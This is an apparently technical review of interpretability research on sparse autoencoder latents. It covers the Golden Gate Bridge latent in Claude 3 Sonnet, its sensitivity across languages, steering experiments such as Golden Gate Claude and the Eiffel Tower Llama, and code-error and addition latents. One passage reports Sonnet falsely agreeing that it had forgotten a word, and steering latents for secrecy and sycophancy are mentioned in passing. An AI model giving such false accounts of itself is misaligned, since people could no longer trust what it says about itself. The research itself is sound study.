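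Other dictionaries have latents for broader categories that include the bridge. In the smallest, the 1M dictionary, latent 1M/887839 responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel, and 1M/3 responds to bridges as a form of transport. Latents become more specific in larger dictionaries, as when one San Francisco latent in the 1M dictionary splits into two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. Both larger dictionaries also have a group for earthquakes in this neighbourhood of latents, where the 1M dictionary has nothing similar.

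Because of feature splitting, the Golden Gate Bridge latent may not be the only latent for the bridge. The dictionary has eleven latents for San Francisco, so some mentions of the bridge could activate a more specific latent instead, as happened with the word "short" in the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues. Only a test of sensitivity would reveal which mentions fail to activate the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

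### Other languages and pictures

Templeton and colleagues tested the latent's sensitivity with what they describe as a basic check. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages and removed any English in brackets, so that the latent could not simply respond to the English name. The published examples are in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In each one, 34M/31164353 had the highest average activation of the dictionary's roughly 12 million live latents.

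The latent's activation on the Chinese sentence is good evidence against the simplest rival description, that it responds only to the English words "Golden Gate", because the sentence shares no letters with them. Not every latent activates across languages. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes one that is most active on "living room" in English and does not activate on French.

The bridge latent is also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text and did not design it to link text with images. Sonnet must therefore represent the pictured bridge partly along the same direction as the written name, and it is unlikely that the latent responds only to particular wording. But the researchers chose the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, a public image library, so the result does not show how many pictures of the bridge the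 latent would miss or how often a similar bridge would activate it.

The Wikipedia check has similar limits. An encyclopedia's opening sentence is an easy case because it names the bridge and gives its location. A novel might mention the bridge only in passing, or refer to it only as "it". The sample of six sentences is also small. A latent that was active on only 61% of such sentences would still pass six independent tests about one time in 20, and these six are not fully independent because their content is so similar.

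A search for the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" would have provided a larger test. A program could collect thousands of ordinary English passages that contain the phrase and count how many activate the latent, without anyone having to write test texts. Because the phrase is a poor proxy for the whole concept, this would measure only the latent's sensitivity to explicit English mentions.

Such a count would be useful because Tian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.24 across 2,061 latents) between a latent's interpretability score and its sensitivity. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 latents to a million. The 34M dictionary is more than 30 times the size of the largest of these, though it belongs to a different model and the trend may not continue at the same rate.

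### The same sentence in two alphabets

A latent can respond to a subject in two languages but not in a third. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) demonstrates this with Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts and ran English, Russian and Serbian versions through Google's Gemma 3 27B. The study covered latents that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, which suggests that they respond to its topic. Each latent also had an automatically written label describing a topic, such as "political leaders". Karne then counted how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. Four of the model's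 62 layers were tested, and the table shows the miss rates for the earliest and latest of them.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---:|---:|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents failed to activate on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Meaning can't explain the difference. One latent labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. A manual check of some of the latents that failed to activate found their labels largely accurate for their strongest examples, so a reader would not have noticed the gap from those examples.

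The miss rates are higher for forms of writing that are rarer on the web. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. Russian accounts for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Karne suggests that latents work best on the forms a model has seen most often, but did not test this by changing the training data.

Parts of the study's design may exaggerate the misses. The study included only latents that were active on English and Russian, so the gap between those languages and Serbian is an upper bound. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. Karne also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent that had been active on the skier's name and then switched off would count as a miss. In some cases, another latent may have taken over.

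The percentages do not apply to the bridge latent. Karne's dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, and a latent for a famous proper name may work better across languages than one for a general subject. But the result shows why a latent that works in Russian and Greek still needs testing in Serbian. Spot checks are least likely to cover the languages with the least training data, which matters to anyone who wants to use a latent to screen text.

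### Does the name describe only the extreme?

Aizi (2024) raised a different objection in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, pointing out that Opus graded the text as irrelevant to the bridge when the latent was active at its median strength. Aizi compared naming the latent after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes something water does in extreme cases.

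The rubric strengthens this objection. A passage about another San Francisco landmark should get at least a 1, because it is related to the bridge. A 0 means Opus found no connection anywhere in the context. If the median grade is 0, weak activity on related landmarks cannot explain most of the low grades. Overlapping directions, a flawed autoencoder, a poor name or mistakes by Opus would have to explain the rest.

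Aizi also objected to how the paper presents weaker examples. Templeton and colleagues sampled them from evenly spaced intervals between zero and the latent's maximum. If activations became exponentially rarer as they got stronger, and averaged a tenth of the maximum, the lowest of ten equal intervals would contain 63% of the active tokens and the top five together would contain only 0.7%. A display with equally many examples from each interval would take half of them from that 0.7%. Aizi proposed printing each interval's share of activations beside its examples so that readers could correct for this.

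Sampling by rank avoids the problem. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) divides a latent's activations into ten groups of equal size. A judge sees four texts from one group and a fifth that doesn't activate the latent, and tries to pick out the fifth, which guessing would do 20% of the time. The test doesn't use the latent's name, so it could help separate two of the explanations for weak activity. If judges did well on the weakest group, its texts would have something in common that "Golden Gate Bridge" fails to capture. If they did no better than chance, a new name would be unlikely to help.

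Templeton and colleagues had already given their main reply to this kind of criticism in the paper. They expect very weak activations to mean little and argue that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also report that rounding small activations to zero can make latents more specific without greatly increasing the reconstruction error. On this view, counting active tokens gives far too much weight to activations that hardly affect Sonnet.

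Weighting each token by its activation increases the bridge's share, though perhaps not by enough. Suppose that only the strongest fifth of active tokens in the invented distribution above are about the bridge. They would contribute 52% of the total activation, so nearly half would still come from text about something else. The real share could be higher or lower, depending on how quickly the latent's activations tail off.

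The case for weighting is also weaker in Sonnet than in a one-layer model. When Templeton and colleagues ablated all the active latents on two prompts, the correlation between a latent's activation and the effect of removing it was only 0.12. The correlation was about 0.81 for an estimate that also accounted for how sensitive the output was to each latent's direction. This experiment compared different latents, so a given latent may still matter more when it is more active. But it shows that a large activation is not, in general, a sign of a large effect, and the paper's claim about the bridge latent's strongest activations needs its own test. A later layer could, for example, combine weak activity in several latents that each have little effect alone.

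A better defence of the latent is that the bridge is rarely mentioned, so the latent can carry a great deal of information about it even if most of the active tokens are unrelated to the name. The same is true of the Arabic-script latent's weak activations. A median grade of 0 therefore doesn't make the latent useless as evidence about the bridge, but not every activation can be read as a mention of it.

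### When the name is safe to use

Specifying an activation threshold resolves much of the dispute. Opus's grades support the claim that the text is almost certainly about the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent is strongly active. They don't support that claim for every activation above zero, which is how the public description reads if taken literally. "Golden Gate Bridge, when strongly active" would be a more accurate label.

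In some newer dictionaries, including those that Karne used, each latent stays at zero until its input passes a threshold learned in training. At layer 31, the median active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active latents were within 10% of theirs. The threshold removes the weakest activity, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining activity fits the label. The high miss rates for Serbian come from these dictionaries, so a threshold doesn't improve sensitivity and may reduce it.

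It is unknown how many genuine mentions of the bridge a threshold would exclude. The Wikipedia sentences mention the bridge clearly and, as expected, activated the latent strongly, but brief or indirect mentions may not. A strong activation is therefore much better evidence that Sonnet is processing the bridge than the lack of one is evidence that it isn't.

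## The Golden Gate Bridge latent: what happens when it is turned up

Templeton and colleagues clamped latent 34M/31164353 at a very high value while Sonnet answered unrelated questions, then checked whether its answers turned to the Golden Gate Bridge.

### How the clamp works

At each token, the researchers split the activations **x** into the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the remaining error. They changed one latent's value in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and ran the remaining layers on the result. If the latent's own activation is $f_i$ and the chosen value is *c*, the new activations are

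$$\mathbf{x}'=\hat{\mathbf{x}}+(c-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i+(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})=\mathbf{x}+(c-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so the dictionary's errors elsewhere do not affect the run. On a prompt unrelated to the bridge, $f_i$ is zero and the clamp adds the vector $c\,\mathbf{d}_i$ at every token. If Sonnet then starts writing about the bridge and the latent activates, the clamp adds that much less, so the total stays at $c$.

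The researchers measured *c* in multiples of the latent's highest activation in the dictionary's training data, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. They usually needed values outside the range seen in that data to get interesting results. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet typically broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely.

Templeton and colleagues suspect that clamping needs such high values because it raises only one latent, whereas a real mention of the bridge raises several related ones together. The bridge latent is the most active one on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

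### What Sonnet wrote

Anthropic reports that Sonnet, when asked about its physical form, normally answers that it has none. With the bridge latent clamped at 10 times its maximum, it answered that it was "the iconic bridge itself", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. The researchers also clamped the transit latent, 1M/3, at five times its maximum and asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. Sonnet's answer changed from its usual "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

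In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with the bridge latent turned up, online for 24 hours. If a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor trained it further, and called the change "precise" and "surgical". That description fits the intervention, which adds one known vector, better than it fits the effects, since the bridge appeared in answers where it was irrelevant.

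### From the output to the name

Templeton and colleagues regard their steering results as compelling evidence that their names for latents match how Sonnet uses them. For the bridge latent, the argument has three premises:

1. The researchers chose the name by looking only at inputs that activate the latent, without using its effects on output.
2. The latent was inactive on the test prompts, so the prompts themselves do not explain why the bridge appeared in the answers.
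3. The answers were about the bridge.

The result connects what activates the latent with what its decoder direction does. If the latent's name had nothing to do with its effect, the clamp could have turned the answers towards any of thousands of other subjects, or produced nonsense, and an answer about the Golden Gate Bridge would have been a remarkable coincidence.

This connection is partly a product of training, which fits the decoder direction to the activations present when the latent is on. Adding that direction to another text's activations makes them more like those of text about the bridge, and language models tend to continue text about a subject with more text about it. The clamp still shows that this one direction is enough to produce text about the bridge. Training did not guarantee this, because the later layers might have relied on other latents, or on the part of the activations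 that the dictionary does not capture.

An output is weaker evidence that a latent has one particular meaning. In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it falsely agreed. When they clamped a latent for inner conflict at twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer, so someone who saw only the outputs could not have worked out which latent was which.

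### Values that no text produces

The most serious objection is that clamping the latent to 10 times its maximum gives the later layers activations unlike those they process in normal use. They may then respond in ways they otherwise never do.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for the parts of a network responsible for such responses. These parts are inactive on natural inputs in a given context, but become active and affect behaviour under an intervention. For example, suppose a neuron in a later layer switches on only when the bridge latent exceeds 20, and the latent never exceeds 4 on real text. Clamping the latent at 40 would switch the neuron on, and the neuron might then push the output towards the bridge. The experiment would appear to confirm the latent's name, but the effect would come from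 a neuron that plays no part in normal processing.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests how often this happens by planting hidden pathways in language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they didn't change the models' ordinary behaviour. Distributed alignment search, an intervention method, uses training to find the part of the activations that produces an expected answer when altered. On a task about gender, when the planted pathways were of a kind visible in single units, 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on them.

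The results are more reassuring for unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units working outside their normal range. But these interventions did not clamp a latent at 10 times its maximum, which could take a model much further from its usual activations. The figure also covers only effects that show up in individual units.

Clamping the latent at a series of values, from normal to extreme, would help test whether the effect comes from a pathway that switches on only at the extreme. If the probability of bridge-related words rose steadily across that range, such a pathway would be a less likely explanation. The objection is weaker for the inner-conflict latent, which needed clamping to only twice its maximum, though even that value is outside the range seen in training.

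### Few prompts and few rival directions

The bridge and transit results are single examples. The public demonstration turned up the bridge latent on many more prompts, and Anthropic reported that replies to most queries mentioned the bridge, but did not give a count or the clamp value.

Another useful comparison is to steer the model along a direction unrelated to the bridge, which shows whether steering by the same amount in any direction would have a similar effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered language models along a direction related to whether an answer is correct, then repeated the test with a random direction and with the part of that random direction at right angles to the correctness direction.

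A random direction would be unlikely to make Sonnet claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, so the answer's content already rules out many of the explanations this control is meant to exclude. Clamping the latent for Alcatraz or the one for San Francisco in general at the same strength would be a stricter test. If that also made Sonnet claim to be the bridge, the effect would not be specific to the bridge latent.

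Templeton and colleagues compared seven other latents with directions they built without a dictionary. For each latent, they took one or two texts that showed the concept and one or two that did not. They averaged the activations at the last token of each group, subtracted one average from the other, and steered Sonnet along the difference. They adjusted the strength by hand until satisfied they had not missed an effect.

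These directions worked about as well as the latents for gender bias and agreement, but only the latents steered Sonnet usefully for the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine).

The comparison favoured the latents because the researchers included only cases where steering with a latent had succeeded. The rival directions came from very few examples, and the researchers judged the results by eye. They acknowledge that directions built from more examples might do as well as latents or better. The bridge latent was not among the seven, so the result is weak evidence about whether its direction is special. A difference in steering quality also would not establish what a latent means, since a rival direction can steer poorly simply because it mixes the concept with other things.

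### Coffee and coffins in Llama 3.1

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the experiment on Sonnet because its weights are not public. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried similar experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used 32 public dictionaries, one per layer, each with 32,768 latents.

Basic steering worked. A latent in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. The model normally continued the prompt "My favorite drink is" with a sentence about margaritas and mojitos, but with the latent turned up, it wrote about coffee. With the latent turned down, it continued a prompt about a Brazilian crop at Swedish breakfasts with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee". Steering also worked with more abstract latents, including one for regret and sadness.

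The strengths for the two latents were 2 and −2. According to the study's list of settings, these numbers multiply the latent's direction rather than its maximum activation, so they aren't comparable with the 10 used for Sonnet.

The paper's title refers to a different latent, in layer 29. Its automatic label is "references to coffee", but it activates on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues steered it at −20 on a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The normal continuation was about a coffin, while the steered one used related words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The model could still continue the funeral scene, so the intervention seems to have suppressed a string of letters rather than the idea of a coffin.

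This is a good example of how steering can correct a latent's name. The choice of prompts matters because "coffee" and "the letters coff" predict the same result in tests on drinks, so those tests alone could not have distinguished the two names.

Other latents were harder to steer predictably:

| Label of the latent | Normal answer | Strength | Steered answer |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Tennis | Baseball | 1 | Soccer, then basketball |
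| Tennis | Baseball | 2 | Tennis, then other sports |
| Effects of coffee on health | Margarita | 5 | Coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | Margarita | 6 and 8 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Hummingbird | 2, 5 and 10 | American robin |

At a strength of 8, the coffee-and-health latent also began to damage the grammar. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to cause chaotic output, and in late layers it had little effect. Three latents in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but affected the output differently.

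Context also mattered. A latent labelled as responding to hazards and influential experiences was also active on "exposure" in photography, and turning it down removed the word from a passage about camera settings. Another, labelled as responding to drinks, especially wine and coffee, was inactive on "coffee" alone but active after phrases such as "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

Ronge and colleagues present these cases as warnings, not as estimates of how often steering fails. Some of the surprises may also be due to chance. They generated text with a fixed random seed and some randomness in word choice, so a small change in probabilities could replace "baseball" with "soccer" even if the latent had nothing to do with soccer. Generating many samples at each strength would show whether tennis was already becoming more likely at a strength of 1.

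They make a similar point about an earlier Anthropic study of 29 latents. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 barely changed a model's score on a general-knowledge test, which suggested that this range was safe. But a latent with no effect would also leave the score unchanged, so researchers testing for side effects also need to test for the intended effect.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude more closely, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He chose a latent in layer 15 whose top activating examples all referred to the Eiffel Tower. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77, so steering at five to 10 times the maximum, as was done with Sonnet, would have meant strengths of roughly 24 to 48, but the model almost always produced gibberish above 20.

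The best strength depended on the prompt. At strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but its response to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect. At strength 11, the business ideas included the Eiffel Tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" degenerated into repetition.

To find a good compromise, Louapre tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and reading fluently. At low strengths the model behaved almost normally. It began to mention the tower, and to lose fluency, when the added vector was about half as long as the layer's typical activations, or about twice the latent's maximum. At that ratio, 10 times the maximum would be about two and a half times as long as the activations, which helps explain the gibberish. A multiple of the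 maximum is therefore a poor way to compare clamps between models.

On 400 new prompts, he compared the model steered at the best setting with an unsteered model told to mention the tower in every response. The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower and 1.35 for following instructions. For fluency, it averaged 0.78, compared with 1.55 for the instructed model. His overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. The steered model scored 0.44 overall and the instructed model 1.67.

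These tests added the vector to the model's existing activations. Clamping increased mentions of the tower without lowering the other grades. Penalizing repeated words and choosing words less randomly also helped, but a plain instruction still worked better.

Louapre also steered eight Eiffel Tower latents in four layers at once, but this improved the results only marginally. That counts against the idea that a single latent needs an extreme value because the latents that usually accompany it are missing, since adding more latents should then have helped more. However, he left out latents for Paris, towers and landmarks, the kind that accompany the bridge latent in Sonnet. His search for good steering strengths for the eight latents was also noisy and may have missed a better combination.

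The experiment supports the narrower claim that a latent named after a landmark can make a second model write about that landmark. The low overall score is evidence that the latent is a poor way to control the model, but not that its name is wrong, since even an accurately named latent may disrupt grammar when it is forced far above its normal range.

### Whether one latent has one effect

Even at normal values, a latent's effect on the next token can vary from one text to another. The latent always adds a vector in the same direction, but later layers combine that vector with everything else in the context.

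In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in Gemma 2 2B. They removed one active latent from the reconstruction and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. They repeated this in up to 64 contexts per latent, then checked whether the changes pointed in a common direction.

The researchers studied two groups of latents. The first came from a test of which country a city is in, where a latent might carry a fixed piece of information. The second came from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, following a made-up rule or translating a word. The table covers three types of dictionary, each with about 65,000 latents.

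| Latents | Number tested | One consistent direction | Looser pattern, usually of a few directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| City and country, activity penalty | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| City and country, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| City and country, nested | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |
| Copying, rules and translation, all types | 239 | 3 | 1.3% |

(The last row counts a latent once for each task that selected it.)

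A latent can be important without having one consistent effect. In a task that required the model to label certain words correctly, removing nine TopK latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. A latent that helps with copying must favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects on the scores need not be the same across prompts.

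A latent with a stable subject may still promote different tokens in different contexts. A bridge latent, for example, might favour "Gate" after "Golden" and "Francisco" after "San". The low counts are therefore not evidence that most names are wrong, and many latents showed no pattern clear enough to classify. But the counts do show that a latent's effect in one context is a poor guide to its effect in others. Clamping a latent to an extreme value may hide this variation, because the same large vector can overwhelm the differences between prompts.

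### What ablation at normal values adds

The clamp does not show whether Sonnet relies on the latent when it processes real text about the bridge. Testing that requires ablating the latent where it is naturally active.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that ablating a latent and steering with it can give very different results. In a small artificial model, pairs of concepts lay in opposite directions along the same line, and the autoencoder learned one latent for each line. Because a latent's activation cannot be negative, each latent was active for only one concept in its pair, and ablating it had no effect on the other. Yet forcing the latent to a negative value produced the other concept, with an effect 143 to 310 times as large as the average effect on everything else.

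The bridge latent is different because it is active on inputs about the bridge. The example is more relevant to experiments that clamp latents below zero, as Templeton and colleagues did with their code-error latent.

The researchers gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated each active latent in turn. The five whose removal most reduced the preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California latent was only the 97th most active on the prompt, so anyone looking only at the most active latents could easily have missed it.

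They then asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer begins with "Boston". The latents for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered most, but those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect. Sonnet used the information about California only when the question required it. Clamping the California latent could not have shown this, because it would probably have pushed both answers towards California. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and other prompts gave less readable results.

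*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports no comparable test for the bridge latent. Such a test would ablate the latent in ordinary passages about the bridge and measure how much worse Sonnet predicts the words that follow. Including passages where the latent is only weakly active would show whether weak activations matter, which clamping cannot show. Related latents might compensate for the ablation, as with the Arabic-script latent, so it would also help to ablate the whole group of latents active on "Bridge".

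## The code-error and addition latents: ruling out simpler descriptions

The examples that activate a latent usually fit more than one description, such as "coffee" and "the letters coff". Templeton and colleagues wrote series of contrasting prompts for two latents, 1M/1013764 and 1M/697189, from their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. They used code in the prompts because they could state exactly whether a program was correct and what it computed.

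### From one misspelling to errors in general

The first prompt is a Python session with a function, `add`, that takes `left` and `right` but returns `left + rihgt`. No variable is named `rihgt`, so calling the function causes an error. Latent 1M/1013764 is active almost continuously once the misspelling appears. The researchers then tested three simple descriptions that would explain this activity.

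| Hypothesis | Test | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in Python | The same misspelling in C and Scheme | Active | A latent limited to Python |
| Misspellings anywhere | "turn rihgt" in English street directions | Inactive | A general detector of misspellings |
| Misspellings in code | Division by zero, and a request to print a message −1 times | Active | A latent limited to misspellings |

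The English prompt contains the string "rihgt", as the programs do, so it also rules out a latent for that string. But the prompt also differs from the programs in that its misspelling is harmless, since a reader still knows which way to turn. A closer comparison would use a harmless misspelling in code. For example, if the function's input were also called `rihgt`, the program would work. If the latent were still active, that would suggest it responds to odd names in code as well as to errors.

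Templeton and colleagues also looked at which texts in the dictionary's training data activate the latent. They found programs that overflow an array, add text to a number, write to an invalid memory address or assert something false, such as `1==2`. They concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code.

The strongest published examples also fit the description "code that will fail", which would cover some of them better than "bugs". Several come from code that someone wrote to fail, with names such as `thisFunctionCrashes`, `hahahaICrash` and `notAValidPythonModule`. Another contains `exit 1`, which is the standard way for a program to report failure and need not be a mistake.

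### Turning the code-error latent up and down

Next, the researchers clamped the latent in three experiments.

1. They gave Sonnet a correct version of `add` and clamped the latent at three times its maximum. Sonnet invented an error message, according to which Python cannot add two whole numbers.
2. They gave it the faulty version and clamped the latent at −5 times its maximum. Sonnet printed 3, the result of `add(1, 2)` if the misspelling were not there.
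3. They repeated the second experiment with an extra `>>>` at the end of the prompt, the sign that Python is ready for a new line of code. Sonnet rewrote the function with `right` spelled correctly.

Templeton and colleagues warn that the third result is sensitive to details of the prompt, but they still take it as evidence of a deep connection between the latent and Sonnet's understanding of bugs. However, language models often repeat earlier text, and the clamp may only have made a misspelled copy less likely than a clean one. Sonnet could then have produced the corrected function without identifying the bug. A stricter test would use a bug that is harder to correct by habit, such as a plus sign where the task calls for a minus.

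The two negative clamps also set the latent to values it never takes on real text, so setting it to zero on faulty code would better test what it normally contributes.

### A rival description: an error message comes next

In a Python session, an error message usually follows an error, so the latent might represent "an error message is about to appear". This would explain why it stays active after the misspelling, why it responds to `exit 1`, and why the first two clamping experiments turned out as they did. Turning the latent up produced an error message, and turning it down removed one, leaving 3 as the obvious output. Choosing between "code error" and this description is like choosing between "DNA sequence" and "DNA comes next".

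One of the original prompts is slight evidence against this rival description. Python treats printing a message −1 times as printing it zero times, so it prints nothing and reports no error, yet the latent was active. But Sonnet did not run the code, and may have predicted an error message.

A direct test would vary the two properties separately, as in these four made-up cases:

| Code | Contains a mistake | Error message follows |
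|---|---|---|
| `1 / 0` | Yes | Yes |
| A function for the average of two numbers that returns `a + b / 2`, called with 2 and 4 | Yes | No, it prints 4.0 instead of 3.0 |
| `cat error.log`, a command that displays a file of old error messages | No | Yes |
| The same function with `(a + b) / 2` | No | No |

A latent for mistakes should be active on the first two cases, and a latent for coming error messages on the first and third. The test would need hundreds of variants of each case and an activation threshold fixed in advance. The researchers should also ask Sonnet to find the mistakes, since a latent cannot reflect a mistake the model doesn't detect. They should record the probability Sonnet assigns to an error message at each point, to check that the third case raises it.

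Templeton and colleagues give no counts or error rates for how well the latent distinguishes code with errors from code without them. They say they have not shown that it covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds. So a program is not shown to be correct just because 1M/1013764 is inactive.

### The addition latent

Latent 1M/697189 is active when a program calls a function that adds numbers, and at the end of such a function's definition. Simpler explanations are that it responds to a particular function name, function calls in general, or a nearby plus sign.

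The researchers tested simpler descriptions of the addition latent with a function called `bar`. The latent was active on the name `bar` when the function returned `x + y` and inactive when it returned `x * y`. The name and the call were the same in both cases, which rules them out as explanations. The latent could still be responding to the plus sign.

In the next pair of programs, `foo` adds its inputs, `goo` multiplies them, and `bar` just calls one of the two. Both programs contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, and they differ by one letter, which determines whether `bar` calls `foo` or `goo`. The latent was active on `bar` only when `bar` called `foo`. A nearby plus sign is therefore not enough to activate the latent, and Sonnet must have connected `bar` with the definition of the function it calls. The latent does not simply track the answer either, since it is already active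 at the end of a definition, before the program supplies any numbers.

The researchers asked Sonnet for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. It normally answered 2 and explained the multiplication correctly. With the latent clamped to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and said the function returns the sum of its inputs. Inputs of 2 and 2 would not have distinguished addition from multiplication, because both give 4.

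Templeton and colleagues also report some evidence about the addition latent at its normal values, but none for the code-error latent. When Sonnet worked out the result of code containing an addition function, 1M/697189 was among the ten latents with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

The published contrasts all use multiplication, so the activation tests don't show whether the latent also responds to subtraction. The clamped answer favours addition, since subtraction would give 1 − 2 = −1. It is also unclear whether the latent represents the operation or the symbol. In Python, `"a" + "b"` joins two pieces of text without adding numbers, while `sum([x, y])` adds numbers without a plus sign. Another useful test would be a function with a misleading name, such as one called `add` that multiplies. As with the code-error latent, there are no counts, so it is unknown how often 1M/697189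 misses an addition function or activates on something else.

### A later latent that flags almost everything

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the claim that language models carry information about whether code is correct. They provide much less evidence that a single latent represents correctness, which the name "code error" might suggest.

The closest comparison is Tahimic and Cheng (2025), *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave Gemma 2 2B short Python problems and recorded which latents were active at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any code. They then looked for latents that predicted whether the model's program would pass the tests. Whether the model's own program will be correct is a different concept from an error in code that the model is reading.

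Their best latent for predicting failure had a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 70.3%, which gives an F1 score of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable and suggest using the latent as an alarm. But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so an alarm that went off every time would be right 70.1% of the time and never miss a failure. Its F1 score would be

$$\frac{2\times0.701\times1}{0.701+1}\approx0.824$$

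If the test problems had the same failure rate as the full set, the latent flagged about 98% of them and did no better on this measure than flagging every problem would. It still carries a little information, since its AUROC was about 0.6. This means it was more active before a failure than before a success in about 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

The high failure rate also largely explains why the best latent for predicting success had an F1 score of only 0.504. Because successes are rarer than failures, always predicting success would score just 0.46. The two F1 scores are therefore weak evidence for the study's conclusion that models represent errors but not correctness.

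Tahimic and Cheng also steered the model by increasing the activation of another latent, which was active more often before correct programs. This repaired 4.04% of the faulty programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the model's usual success rate, that means about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 problems.

They also changed the model's weights so that it could no longer add anything to its activations along this latent's direction. This broke 83.6% of the previously correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control latent. But the output was often only comments or empty, and the latent mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks. "Start writing code" is therefore a simpler description than "write correct code". Testing the changed model on problems that the original normally gets wrong would help distinguish the two descriptions. If the incorrect programs also disappeared,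 the model would need this direction to write any code, correct or not.

A latent chosen in the same way for incorrect programs promoted versions of the word "eight", and turning it up made the model repeat the digit 8. Tahimic and Cheng acknowledge that their selection method failed here, and the failure shows that a statistical association with errors is not enough to name a latent.

### Rivals in studies of code correctness

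Other researchers have looked for signs of correctness in a model's full activations, using directions or classifiers instead of single latents. Their work shows how to test competing descriptions on many examples at once.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a classifier on Qwen3-4B's activations to predict whether the model would solve a programming task, again before it wrote any code. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.881 across 444 tasks. Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, so it could have explained some of this result. Di Cicco subtracted the estimated effect of prompt length from each activation value and retrained the classifier. The AUROC fell only to 0.842, so length explains little of the result.

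Task difficulty remains a strong alternative explanation for the classifier's predictions. The classifier cannot be detecting an error in the code, because no code exists yet at that point, and it may simply be recognising hard tasks. Testing it separately on the easy, medium and hard tasks would show how much it can predict beyond their difficulty rating.

Comparing correct and incorrect programs for the same task removes this problem. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to find a direction that ranked programs better than the model's own confidence did. But two programs for the same task can also differ in style, length and variable names, and the direction might reflect any of these.

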